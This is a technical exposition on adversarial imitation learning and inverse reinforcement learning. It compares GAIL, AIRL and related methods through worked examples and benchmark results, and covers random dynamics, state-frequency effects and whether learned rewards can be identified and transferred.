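Finn and colleagues conclude from their equivalence that a GAIL policy optimises a cost learned through maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, although nobody can recover that cost from the classifier. Their proof requires a discriminator that contains q. GAIL's discriminator doesn't contain q, so the claim needs a separate check. We can check it on the commuter's choice of route, which is a single decision and small enough to solve exactly.

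| | Motorway | Main road | Back streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| GAIL policy, λ = 1 | 38.8% | 32.5% | 28.7% |
| Reward −log(1 − D), λ = 1 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| GAIL policy, λ = 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Reward −log(1 − D), λ = 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With λ = 1, exponentiating and normalising the three rewards gives exactly the policy in the row above. The policy is therefore soft-optimal for the discriminator's cost, as the duality argument requires, and the claim is correct in this sense. But the discriminator's cost is not the maximum-likelihood cost, which would separate the motorway from the main road by log(0.5 / 0.3) = 0.51 rather than 0.18. The penalty ψ has shrunk the differences, so the policy is more random than the commuter.

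With λ = 0, the policy matches the commuter perfectly and all the rewards are equal. Ho and Ermon used λ = 0 for every task except Reacher, where they tried a weight of 0.001, so the algorithm as they usually ran it leaves no maximum-entropy cost in the final classifier. *f-IRL* (2020) likewise classifies GAIL as a method that matches state–action frequencies without recovering a reward, because the optimal discriminator ends at 1/2 everywhere.

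### Methods classified by divergence

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, classify imitation methods by the divergence between the expert's state–action frequencies and the policy's. For an optimal classifier with logit ℓ, the policy's reward determines the divergence. Their list includes the single-step method adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which uses the logit as its reward. It also includes FAIRL, their variant of AIRL for the forward divergence. The table adds the log D loss and Goodfellow's maximum-likelihood reward.

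| Policy's reward | Method | Divergence whose gradient the policy follows |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ | AIRL | Reverse Kullback–Leibler |
| log(1 + e^ℓ), or −log(1 − D) | GAIL | Jensen–Shannon |
| −log(1 + e^(−ℓ)), or log D | Common variant of GAIL | Reverse Kullback–Leibler minus twice Jensen–Shannon |
| e^ℓ | Goodfellow's maximum-likelihood reward | Forward Kullback–Leibler |
| −ℓe^ℓ | FAIRL | None of these (see below) |

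The entry for GAIL differs from the original paper's. Ghasemipour and colleagues write that GAIL's policy maximises log D, and conclude that its reward only discourages the policy from doing something more often than the expert. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* gives GAIL's reward as log(1 + e^ℓ), which agrees with Ho and Ermon's derivation, and lists log D as a separate heuristic with an unnamed divergence. GAIL's actual reward mainly encourages the policy to do things it does less often than the expert.

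FAIRL's entry also needs correcting. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that the average of −ℓe^ℓ over the policy's samples is proportional to minus the forward divergence. This is true of its value, but a policy step holds the reward fixed, so the gradient lacks a term. That term averages to zero for the reverse divergence, as in the policy-loss identity, but not for the forward divergence. Suppose the policy takes the motorway on 40% of drives, the main road on 40% and the back streets on 20%. FAIRL's rewards are −0.28, 0.22 and 0, so the next step makes the main road more common, although the policy already overuses it. The reward e^ℓ gives 1.25, 0.75 and 1, which correctly favours the motorway.

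Ghasemipour and colleagues designed their main experiment to find out why adversarial methods do so much better than behavioural cloning with few demonstrations. These methods might do better because they match the states the expert visits as well as the actions taken there, or because they concentrate on some modes of the expert's behaviour instead of covering all of them. With four demonstrations on a simulated four-legged robot, behavioural cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. FAIRL was meant to minimise the forward divergence, as behavioural cloning does, so they concluded that matching states explains the gain. That inference is weaker if FAIRL's updates don't follow the forward divergence, even though FAIRL evidently works on these tasks.

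They left the question about modes open, because answering it would take tasks where experts behave in several distinct ways. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues studied such demonstrations in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019), and report that both GAIL and behavioural cloning often interpolate wrongly between modes. The bollard example is consistent with this, since the Jensen–Shannon divergence is slightly lower for the broad policy. If the two groups of drivers were much further apart, it would be lower for a policy that chose one side.

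A divergence with a suitable optimum can still be hard to minimise. In *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020) tried different divergences for demonstrations that record the expert's observations but not its actions, and found that minimising them by reinforcement learning was prone to numerical instability. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* drops the requirement that the reward come from a divergence. It uses a language model to propose new reward functions of ℓ, starting from those of AIRL, GAIL, FAIRL and the log D variant, and keeps the ones whose trained policies come closest to the expert. The function found this way outperformed all four on tasks outside the search, but it has no theoretical guarantee of convergence.

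## Does the result hold for random dynamics and single-step classifiers?

The results so far mostly assume deterministic dynamics and a classifier of whole trajectories. But dynamics can be random, as when a robot slips or a card player draws an unknown card, and the most widely used adversarial methods classify single steps. With random dynamics, a trajectory classifier usually fits a model of behaviour that no policy could produce. A single-step classifier can still give half the likelihood gradient, but only if its scores are already the log-probabilities of a policy.

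### Transition probabilities cancel in the logit

Let P(s′|s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy π then produces a trajectory with probability

q(τ) = P(s₀) Π_t π(a_t|s_t) P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)

Nobody can evaluate this for a robot with unknown dynamics, which seems to rule out a classifier that contains q. The usual way round the problem is to put the same transition probabilities into the model:

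p_θ(τ) = (1/Z_θ) P(s₀) Π_t P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t) exp(r_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}))

This model starts from the environment's own randomness and tilts it towards trajectories with high rewards. Its log-ratio to the policy is

log p_θ(τ) − log q(τ) = Σ_t [r_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) − log π(a_t|s_t)] − log Z_θ

The starting-state and transition probabilities cancel, so with log Ẑ in place of log Z_θ, a classifier can compute this logit from only the rewards and the policy's action probabilities. The earlier algebra still holds, including the surrogate identity and the guarantee that the best fitted density is p. But the gradients match exactly only if the sampler equals p_θ, and with random dynamics there may be no policy that samples from p_θ.

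### A gamble that the tilted model always seems to win

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action with reward 0 and a risky action with reward +2 or −2, each equally likely. The tilted model weights each trajectory by its transition probability times the exponential of its reward.

| Trajectory | Payoff | Weight | Tilted model | Soft-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
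| Risky, wins | +2 | 3.69 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Risky, loses | −2 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The tilted model gambles 79% of the time. A soft-optimal agent gambles 50% of the time, because both options have an average payoff of 0. The tilted model also wins 98% of its gambles, which no policy can do, because a policy can't affect the coin.

Gleave and Toyer give the general reason. If a transition has probability ε, no policy can make a trajectory containing it more probable than ε. In the tilted model, a high enough reward can bring that trajectory's probability close to 1. The model in effect lets the agent choose the outcome of a random transition for a penalty of −log ε, which is 0.69 for a coin toss. In their example, adapted from Ziebart's thesis, a long safe path leads to a reward of 1, while a shortcut leads to the same reward half the time and to a reward of −100 otherwise. If later rewards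 are discounted enough, the tilted model makes the shortcut more probable than the safe path.

### Causal entropy

Ziebart's remedy was to maximise a different entropy. The causal entropy of a policy is

H(π) = E_π[−Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t)]

Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, each conditioned on what the agent knows at that moment. The entropy of the whole trajectory distribution is larger because it also includes the randomness of the transitions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the difference "bonus entropy". If every payoff in the gamble were 0, an agent maximising causal entropy would gamble half the time, while one maximising trajectory entropy would gamble two thirds of the time, because the coin toss adds entropy.

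The tilted model already leaves out this bonus, since with zero payoffs it also gambles half the time. Its error is in how it values uncertain outcomes. Without discounting, the policy that maximises expected reward plus causal entropy satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s′) + V(s′)], V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a), π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here Q is the soft action value and V is the soft value of the state. The agent takes an ordinary average over outcomes and uses log-sum-exp only for its own choices, while the tilted model uses log-sum-exp for both. Its value for the gamble is log E[exp(payoff)] = log 3.76 = 1.33, although the average payoff is 0. With deterministic dynamics, each action has a single outcome, so the two calculations give the same result. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the two models as identical in that case.

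The causal-entropy model has its own likelihood, whose gradient Gleave and Toyer derive:

E_p[∇r_θ(τ)] − E_{π_θ}[∇r_θ(τ)]

The gradient has the same form as before, but the second average is over the behavior of the soft-optimal policy π_θ in the real environment, so it can be estimated directly with samples from a trained policy.

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine set out to solve the causal-entropy problem but write down the tilted model, and Kang does the same in the formal version of the argument. When the dynamics are random, proving that a classifier matches the tilted model's gradient does not prove that it matches the causal-entropy gradient.

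### What the trajectory classifier learns from the gamble

Suppose the expert is soft-optimal, the policy already matches the expert exactly, and the reward model starts with the true payoffs of 0, +2 and −2. The causal-entropy gradient is then zero. With the best Ẑ, however, the classifier's logits are 0, 2 and −2, and its outputs are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.12. The discriminator gradient for the three rewards is (0, −0.19, 0.19), so training lowers the reward for winning and raises the reward for losing, even though both were correct.

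It stops when all three scores are equal. The best fitted density is the demonstrations' density, which contains the same transition probabilities as the model. Cancelling them leaves

r(τ) = Σ_t log π_E(a_t|s_t) + log Ẑ

where π_E is the expert's policy. The expert chooses each action half the time, so every trajectory gets the score log 0.5 + log Ẑ. The classifier has learned a constant and lost the payoffs.

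Substituting log π_E = Q − V shows what goes missing in longer tasks:

Σ_t log π_E(a_t|s_t) = Σ_t r_t − V(s₀) − Σ_t [r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − Q(s_t, a_t)]

The last bracket is the agent's luck at step t, meaning how much better the outcome was than the average outcome of that action. With a fixed starting state, the best trajectory score is therefore the total reward minus the total luck, plus a constant. Deterministic dynamics involve no luck, so the classifier recovers each trajectory's total reward up to a constant. In the gamble, the payoffs are entirely luck, so they cancel out of the score.

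A score that depends only on the action would avoid the problem in a single gamble, because it would learn the average payoff of each action. It wouldn't help in longer tasks, where random transitions lead to states with better or worse prospects.

A restricted reward model can also cause a less obvious error, in the estimated scale of the reward. Suppose the gamble pays +3 or −1 with equal probability, and the reward is θ times the payoff. An expert with θ = 1 takes this gamble 73% of the time. The causal-entropy likelihood peaks at the correct value, θ = 1, but the tilted model's likelihood peaks at about 0.10. Under the tilted model, an expert with θ = 1 would gamble 91% of the time and win almost always. The real expert loses half of these gambles, so the tilted model fits the data best with a small θ, which would mean that the expert hardly cares about money.

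The policy's update does not have this problem. Transition probabilities also cancel in the divergence from the policy to the model:

KL(q‖p_θ) = E_q[Σ_t (log π(a_t|s_t) − r_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}))] + log Z_θ

A policy that minimises this divergence maximises expected reward plus causal entropy, whatever the dynamics. With the original payoffs, it gambles half the time, like the soft-optimal agent, and no policy can reduce the divergence below 0.87. With the constant score that the classifier ends up learning, the policy also gambles half the time. Imitation therefore succeeds in this example, but the classifier does not recover the payoffs.

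### From trajectories to single steps

The trajectory logit is a sum with one term per step, r_θ − log π(a|s). Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, uses a single term as the logit of a classifier for single steps. Writing f(s, a) for the learned score and applying the sigmoid gives

D(s, a) = 1 / (1 + exp(log π(a|s) − f(s, a))) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

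Positive examples are state–action pairs from the demonstrations, and negative examples are pairs from the policy. In the full version of the method, f also depends on the next state through a shaping term. The policy's reward is the logit f − log π, so its total over an episode is again the score plus an entropy bonus.

Kang calls this classifier a local surrogate. It is one step's contribution to the trajectory logit. It differs from the best classifier for that step alone, which would have to account for all the histories that could have led to the state.

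Let ρ_E(s, a) and ρ_π(s, a) be the expected numbers of times per episode that the expert and the policy take action a in state s. The discriminator gradient has the same form as for trajectories:

Σ_{s,a} [ρ_E(s, a)(1 − D(s, a)) − ρ_π(s, a)D(s, a)] ∇f(s, a)

To compare it with maximum likelihood, Fu and colleagues rewrite it as an importance-sampled gradient. Let μ = (ρ_E + ρ_π)/2 be the mixture that the classifier sees. The gradient is then Σ ρ_E∇f − Σ μ · 2D∇f. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of 2D by the policy's state frequency ρ_π(s) gives

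2D(s, a) = p̂(s, a) / μ̂(s, a), where p̂(s, a) = ρ_π(s) exp f(s, a) and μ̂ = (p̂ + ρ_π)/2

A true importance-sampled likelihood gradient would use the model's step frequencies, p_θ(s, a), instead of the local density p̂, and the real mixture μ instead of μ̂. Fu and colleagues state that the two gradients match "when π maximizes the policy objective", so that p̂ = p_θ.

### The sampler-consistency conditions

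Kang separates this claim into two conditions. The first, μ = μ̂, is that the mixture implied by the score equals the mixture the classifier is actually given. The weights then cancel, and the discriminator gradient becomes Σ(ρ_E − p̂)∇f. The second, p̂ = p_θ, turns this expression into the tilted model's likelihood gradient.

Half of each mixture is ρ_π, so μ = μ̂ holds exactly only if the other halves are also equal, which means p̂ = ρ_E. Then Σ(ρ_E − p̂)∇f is zero and the reward doesn't change. Kang describes the condition as an approximation, and it may be a good one near the end of training, but we can't use it to show that the gradients match earlier.

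A match during training has to come from the argument that produced the factor of one half for trajectories. If exp f(s, a) = π(a|s) for every pair, D is 1/2 everywhere and the gradient is

½ Σ_{s,a} (ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a)) ∇f(s, a)

This requires exp f to sum to one over the actions in each state, because π does. Training the policy to its optimum does not guarantee that.

Suppose there is one state with two actions, the scores are f = (1, 0), and the demonstrations are split 50/50. Dividing exp f = (2.718, 1) by its sum, 3.718, gives the soft-optimal policy (0.731, 0.269). The table shows the gradients when the policy is at this optimum.

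| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gradient | −0.231 | 0.231 |
| Discriminator gradient, f = (1, 0) | −0.470 | −0.106 |
| Discriminator gradient, f = (−0.313, −1.313) | −0.116 | 0.116 |

With the original scores, D is 0.788 for both actions. Training the classifier lowers both scores, although maximum likelihood would raise the second. Subtracting log 3.718 = 1.313 from both scores leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged but makes exp f sum to one over the two actions. The discriminator gradient is then exactly half the likelihood gradient.

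A wrong Ẑ caused the same kind of error in the trajectory classifier, but there one number could correct it for all trajectories. A single-step classifier has a separate constant for every state, much as Mnih and Teh's language models had one for every context, and f must learn them all. Subtracting log Σ_a exp f(s, a) from the score in each state would enforce the condition. This takes little computation with a handful of actions, but it requires an integral when actions are continuous.

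Gleave and Toyer prove the factor-of-one-half result for deterministic dynamics, assuming that exp f adds up to one over the actions in every state. Under the same assumption, the result also holds for random dynamics, provided that f depends only on the state and action and the comparison is with the causal-entropy likelihood. The soft value at the last step is log 1 = 0, and working backwards, it is zero at every earlier step too, whatever the transition probabilities. The policy exp f is then soft-optimal for the reward f, and f is its own soft advantage. The single-step classifier can therefore match the right likelihood in a setting where the trajectory classifier fits the wrong model. The limitation is that f is a soft advantage, which describes how good an action is compared with the alternatives in that state, including its effect on later rewards.

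### State frequencies enter the score

In the trajectory classifier, log q accounts for every change in the policy, so the best reward stays fixed. The single-step classifier subtracts only log π(a|s), which leaves out how often the policy reaches the state. For a fixed policy, the best logit is log ρ_E(s, a) − log ρ_π(s, a). Adding log π(a|s) back gives

f*(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s))

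If the expert visits a junction on 20% of drives and the policy visits it on 5%, every action there gets an extra log 4 ≈ 1.39. This extra term disappears if the policy starts visiting the junction as often as the expert, even though the expert's preferences haven't changed. Fu and colleagues derive f* = log π_E only for the end of training, when the policy has matched the expert.

For the best score f*, summing exp f* over the actions gives ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s). This sum equals one at every state exactly when the policy visits each state as often as the expert does. A classifier trained to its optimum before then will violate the condition for matching gradients.

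The extra term helps the policy by supplying the state part of the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence that AIRL's policy minimises. Without it, the policy would have no incentive to return to states it visits too rarely.

But the extra term can also make training oscillate. Suppose a driver takes the motorway on 80% of days and the back streets on 20%, and each route continues with one more step that involves no choice. The policy starts at 50/50. The best classifier gives the later step a score of log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 on the motorway and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 on the back streets. The scores at the first turn are already log 0.8 and log 0.2. A complete policy update, which fully optimises total score plus entropy, adds the two scores for each route and takes the back streets on only 6% of drives. Refitting the classifier then raises the score of the later step on the back streets, and the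 next complete policy update returns to exactly 50%. This cycle repeats forever. With a trajectory classifier, the best score is log p plus a constant, where p is the driver's probability of taking the route, so the first complete policy update would already reach 20%.

Practical implementations normally take small policy steps, which avoid such a large overshoot. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) identifies the source of the mismatch in AIRL's policy update. An adversarial generator would treat the whole logit, including the old policy's log-probability, as a fixed reward. AIRL instead holds only f fixed and lets log π change with the policy, and no known adversarial formulation gives the generator this objective. The paper derives an imitation method without an adversarial game and shows that AIRL is an instance of it. As with the trajectory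 classifier, whether log π is held fixed makes no difference to the first small policy step.

### Why practice moved to single steps

The trajectory classifier has high variance, even in deterministic tasks, where these complications might otherwise make it preferable. If the log-ratio at each step varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the sum over 1,000 steps would have a standard deviation of about 9.5. A typical deviation would then change the density ratio by a factor of roughly 13,000. The classifier also gets only one label per trajectory, so it has few examples and little information about which steps distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's.

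Fu and colleagues tested Finn and colleagues' trajectory classifier, which they call GAN-GCL (generative adversarial network guided cost learning), and knew of no earlier tests. They gave GAN-GCL, GAIL and AIRL 50 expert demonstrations each on four simulated control tasks and averaged the scores over five runs. The expert was a policy trained on the true reward.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
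|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | −262 | 461 | −11 | −671 |
| GAIL | −226 | 1,359 | 140 | 1,643 |
| AIRL | −205 | 1,239 | 139 | 1,840 |
| Expert | −180 | 1,538 | 141 | 1,811 |

On Swimmer, GAN-GCL did no better than random actions, which scored −12. It came reasonably close to the other methods only on Pendulum, the simplest task. Fu and colleagues found that a trajectory discriminator overfits easily and gives the policy a poor learning signal. Fifty demonstrations give the discriminator only fifty positive examples, whereas a single-step classifier gets one from every step, though neighbouring steps are strongly correlated.

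GAIL and AIRL performed about equally well. GAIL's classifier classifies single steps but does not contain the policy's action probability, so this term is unlikely to explain the improvement over GAN-GCL. Classifying single steps is the more plausible explanation. The experiment measured how well the policies imitated the expert in the environment where they had trained, which provides little evidence about whether the learned scores were right.

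### What newer comparisons find

Later experiments are less favourable to AIRL. *FM-IRL* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares a new method with several older ones on six tasks, using four random seeds for each. The table shows success rates for the first four tasks and average returns for the two walking robots. The last column shows behavioural cloning with a diffusion model as the policy.

| Task | AIRL | GAIL | Behavioural cloning |
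|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2d (navigation) | 82% | 69% | 56% |
| Ant-goal (navigation) | 55% | 65% | 82% |
| Hand-rotate (manipulation) | 46% | 93% | 91% |
| Fetch-pick (manipulation) | 0% | 28% | 83% |
| Hopper (locomotion) | 8 | 2,922 | 1,433 |
| Walker2d (locomotion) | −5 | 1,698 | 2,204 |

AIRL beat GAIL in the maze and failed completely on three of the other tasks. Early termination may explain the two locomotion results. Episodes of Hopper and Walker2d end when the robot falls, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) shows that the form of the adversarial reward strongly affects results in tasks whose episodes can end early. AIRL's reward is the logit, which is negative for any step the classifier labels as the policy's. If it averages −3 per step, a robot that stays up for 1,000 steps collects −3,000, while one that falls after ten steps collects only −30. Early in training, falling over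 can therefore be the best strategy. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive and so favours staying upright.

This bias can also make a method look better than it is. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding that a constant positive reward is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour on Hopper. The mistake is to set the reward after an episode ends to zero instead of learning it. They recommend comparing existing algorithms on tasks whose episodes all have the same length.

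Wan and colleagues do not test this explanation, and it can't be complete. Their method also uses the logit as its reward, but scores 3,359 on Hopper and 4,164 on Walker2d. Its more powerful classifier might prevent the early collapse, or its penalty that keeps the policy's actions close to the expert's might. The failure on Fetch-pick, where the robot must grasp a block and carry it to a goal, also needs another explanation.

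Implementation details make such comparisons hard to interpret. A method's name doesn't even determine its reward, since the implementations in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) use the logit for both GAIL and AIRL. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) notes that the field lacks proper comparisons, and reports a study of more than 500,000 agents trained on ten control tasks. The study varied more than 50 settings, including four reinforcement learning algorithms and seven ways to regularise the discriminator. Dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning, often worked about as well as regularisers designed for adversarial training. With so many settings, a score near zero on four seeds could reflect poor tuning as much as a weakness of the method.

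*Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026) tested AIRL on three of the 2018 tasks, Pendulum, Ant and Half-Cheetah, and on three tasks with discrete actions. Over ten runs per task, AIRL eventually learned effective policies, but more slowly and less steadily than the paper's hybrid method, which adds a supervised loss that pulls the policy towards the expert's actions. Unlike AIRL, the hybrid can also fit the environment's true rewards where these are available.

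They also tried heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with random cards, hidden information and a payoff only at the end of each hand. They trained one agent on AIRL's learned score, another on the hybrid's, and a third on the game's actual payoffs. Against the agent trained on actual payoffs, the AIRL agent lost 693 thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand, while the hybrid agent won 96. Professional players consider 50 a sizeable margin. The hybrid used no true rewards here, so its advantage came from the supervised loss and from noise added to the classifier's inputs.

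Payoffs in poker depend on luck as well as decisions, but the result doesn't show that random dynamics caused AIRL's failure. The players' cards are also partly hidden, and the demonstrations contain no folds because the records don't reveal folded cards. A method that learns only from hands in which experts kept playing has little chance to learn when they would fold.

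## Can the learned reward be identified and reused?

Good imitation in the training environment is weak evidence that a learned reward is correct, because many different rewards produce the same behaviour there. Rewards with the same soft-optimal policy give the demonstrations the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood can't distinguish them. A classifier whose gradient matches the likelihood gradient can't distinguish them either. The choice of reward matters when someone uses it to train a new policy in a changed environment, which is one of the main reasons for learning a reward.

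### Potential shaping

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and changes the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The new reward lowers the soft value of every action in state s by Φ(s), which leaves the policy unchanged because it depends only on differences between those values. Over a whole episode, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only those of the first and last states. If all episodes start in the same state and end with zero potential, shaping adds the same constant to every trajectory's score, so a trajectory classifier can't detect it.

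Kang states that, in a fixed environment, two rewards that depend on the state and action have the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend this to continuous states and actions, and add that we also can't infer rewards for events that never happen under the expert's policy from its behaviour.

Suppose a driver leaves home and turns left to a bridge or right to a tunnel, both of which lead to the destination. The reward is −1 for the bridge, −3 for the tunnel and 0 for either turn, and γ = 1. A soft-optimal driver turns left on 88% of days. Let each place's potential be its soft value: −0.87 for home, −1 for the bridge, −3 for the tunnel and 0 for the destination. Now suppose a new road layout swaps the turns, so that left leads to the tunnel and right to the bridge.

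| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left | 0 | −0.13 |
| Turning right | 0 | −2.13 |
| Bridge | −1 | 0 |
| Tunnel | −3 | 0 |
| Left turns, original roads | 88% | 88% |
| Left turns, swapped roads | 12% | 88% |

The shaped reward for turning left includes the advantage of the bridge. After the swap, a policy trained on this reward still turns left and usually ends up in the tunnel. Its average true reward is −2.76, compared with −1.24 for a policy trained on the true reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a learned reward is not guaranteed to transfer to different dynamics when the reward may take any form.

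Some predictions are correct despite the ambiguity. If the roads stay the same but the bridge now has a toll worth one unit, subtracting 1 from either reward gives the correct new figure of 73% left turns. Rawat and Rust cite work in economics that identifies which predictions about changed circumstances remain reliable.

### What a perfect classifier learns

Single-step adversarial training would also learn the shaped reward in the table. When the policy has matched the expert and the classifier is optimal, the score in AIRL's classifier is f = log π_E(a|s), the soft advantage. Here its values are log 0.88 = −0.13 and log 0.12 = −2.13, which anyone could compute by counting turns. Kang points out that economists have long used the same log-probabilities as the starting point for estimating preferences, so a perfect adversarial solution adds no information about the reward.

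As a reward, log π_E fits the demonstrations perfectly, and its soft-optimal policy is π_E itself. But so do many others. For any function v of the state,

r(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)|s, a]

has the same soft-optimal policy, with v as its soft value. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as one remaining degree of freedom per state. With 16 states and 4 actions, for example, a reward has 64 entries, while the expert's action probabilities supply only 48 independent numbers.

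### Splitting the score into reward and shaping

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tries to remove the shaping by building it into the classifier. The full version of AIRL uses the score

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

with separate neural networks for g and h. After training, one keeps g as the reward and throws h away. The hope is that h will absorb all the shaping.

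Kang gives a careful proof that this works under certain conditions. Suppose the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic. The soft advantage is then

log π_E(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the expert's soft value. An exact adversarial solution makes f equal to this expression on every possible transition. Writing δ = g − r and Δ = h − V for the errors in the two networks, and subtracting, gives

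δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0

If two actions in s lead to different states x and y, the equation holds for both, so Δ(x) = Δ(y). Two states are linked if some state can reach either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If every state is linked to every other, Δ is a constant c. The equation then gives δ = (1 − γ)c, so g is the true reward plus a constant.

The constant is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but if episodes can end early, it can cause the same kind of bias as in the Hopper and Walker2d tests.

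#### A reward that depends only on the state

If g may depend on the action, the proof fails at once. With deterministic dynamics, one can choose any h and set

g(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) − γh(s′) + h(s)

The score is then exactly right, whatever h is. Choosing h = 0 gives back the soft advantage.

Restricting g to states doesn't help if the true reward depends on actions. Suppose the driver also dislikes left turns, and a left turn lowers the reward by three units. On the original roads, the bridge route is now worth −4 and the tunnel route −3. A state-only g cannot penalize the turn, so it penalizes the bridge instead and ranks it one unit below the tunnel. After the swap, the bridge no longer requires a left turn, but most drivers following the learned reward still take the tunnel.

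Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also hurt imitation. In Fu and colleagues' benchmark experiments, AIRL with a state-only reward scored 892 on Half-Cheetah, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version. On Swimmer, the two versions scored almost the same. Rawat and Rust consider state-only rewards unrealistic for most economic applications, where people care about what they buy or do as well as the state they are in.

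#### Deterministic dynamics

Random dynamics can make an exact match impossible, because the score f depends on which next state occurs and log π_E(a|s) does not. A variant of AIRL replaces h(s′) with an estimate of its average over next states. Kang explains that this fixes the mismatch, but that under random dynamics the equation for the errors still constrains only averages of Δ.

A four-state example shows the difficulty. In state S, the agent chooses between a safe action that leads to C and a gamble that leads to A or B with equal probability. From A, B or C, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four. Lowering the reward of A by one and raising the reward of B by one changes their soft values by the same amounts, so the average value after every action stays the same. The expert behaves exactly as before, although g now has errors of −1 at A and +1 at B.

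All four states are linked here, because A can reach any of them in one step. The example therefore contradicts the general theorem in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which requires linked states but not deterministic dynamics. For random dynamics, Kang adds the condition that only a constant Δ has the same average after every action in each state. If a later environment let the agent choose between A and B directly, the wrong reward could reverse its preference.

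#### Linked states

The driver's road network is deterministic, but its states are not all linked. The bridge and the tunnel are linked because home leads to both. The destination is not linked to either, because they lead only to it. Adding 10 to g at the bridge and the tunnel, and 10 to h at home, the bridge and the tunnel, leaves every score f unchanged.

This error doesn't matter after the swap, because every route still passes through the bridge or the tunnel, but it does matter if a direct road to the destination opens. Under the true reward, the direct road is better, with 0 against −1 for the bridge. Under the learned reward, the bridge route gets +9, so the detour looks better. Letting the driver wait at any point would link all the states, if the demonstrations recorded how often the driver waited.

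#### An exact solution

Training never reaches an exact solution, and some of the remaining error ends up in g. Until the policy visits every state as often as the expert does, the best score includes the state-frequency term from the previous section. A state-only g can absorb this whole term, which makes a junction that the policy visits too rarely look more rewarding than it is. Splitting the score into g and h cannot remove this error, because the error isn't a shaping term.

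Finite data also cause errors. An action that the expert takes 1% of the time in some state has a soft advantage of about −4.6; at 0.01%, the soft advantage is about −9.2. A hundred demonstrated choices in that state may be too few to distinguish these cases, because even at the 1% rate the action has a 37% chance of never appearing.

### Known payoffs and second environments

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the payoff of one action in every state. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, for example, the action is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model. Call this anchor action a₀. Rearranging the formula for the soft advantage gives

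V(s) = r(s, a₀) − log π_E(a₀|s) + γE[V(s′)|s, a₀]

Everything on the right except V is known or can be estimated. For γ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, which one can find by iteration. The other rewards then follow from

r(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)|s, a]

This works with random dynamics and rewards that depend on actions, even if the states aren't linked. It requires the transition probabilities or a good estimate of them.

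Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can fit. Rawat and Rust warn that it is "far from innocuous". Both are right, as the driver example shows. If an economist sets the payoffs of the bridge, the tunnel and the right turn to zero for convenience, the calculation gives the left turn a reward of 2. These rewards fit the driver's behaviour perfectly but fail after the swap. With the correct payoffs of −1, −3 and 0, the calculation gives the left turn its true reward of 0.

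An anchor can also let AIRL recover rewards that depend on actions, by fixing the potential h. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction in which readers can stop at any episode. The study uses stopping as the anchor, giving it a payoff of zero and no future value. The choice of zero is an economic judgement that can't be tested with the reading data.

Another solution is to observe the expert in a second environment. If the driver also used the swapped roads, they would turn right on 88% of days. A preference for the bridge can explain both records, but a preference for left turns cannot. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors in one environment, determine the reward up to a constant.

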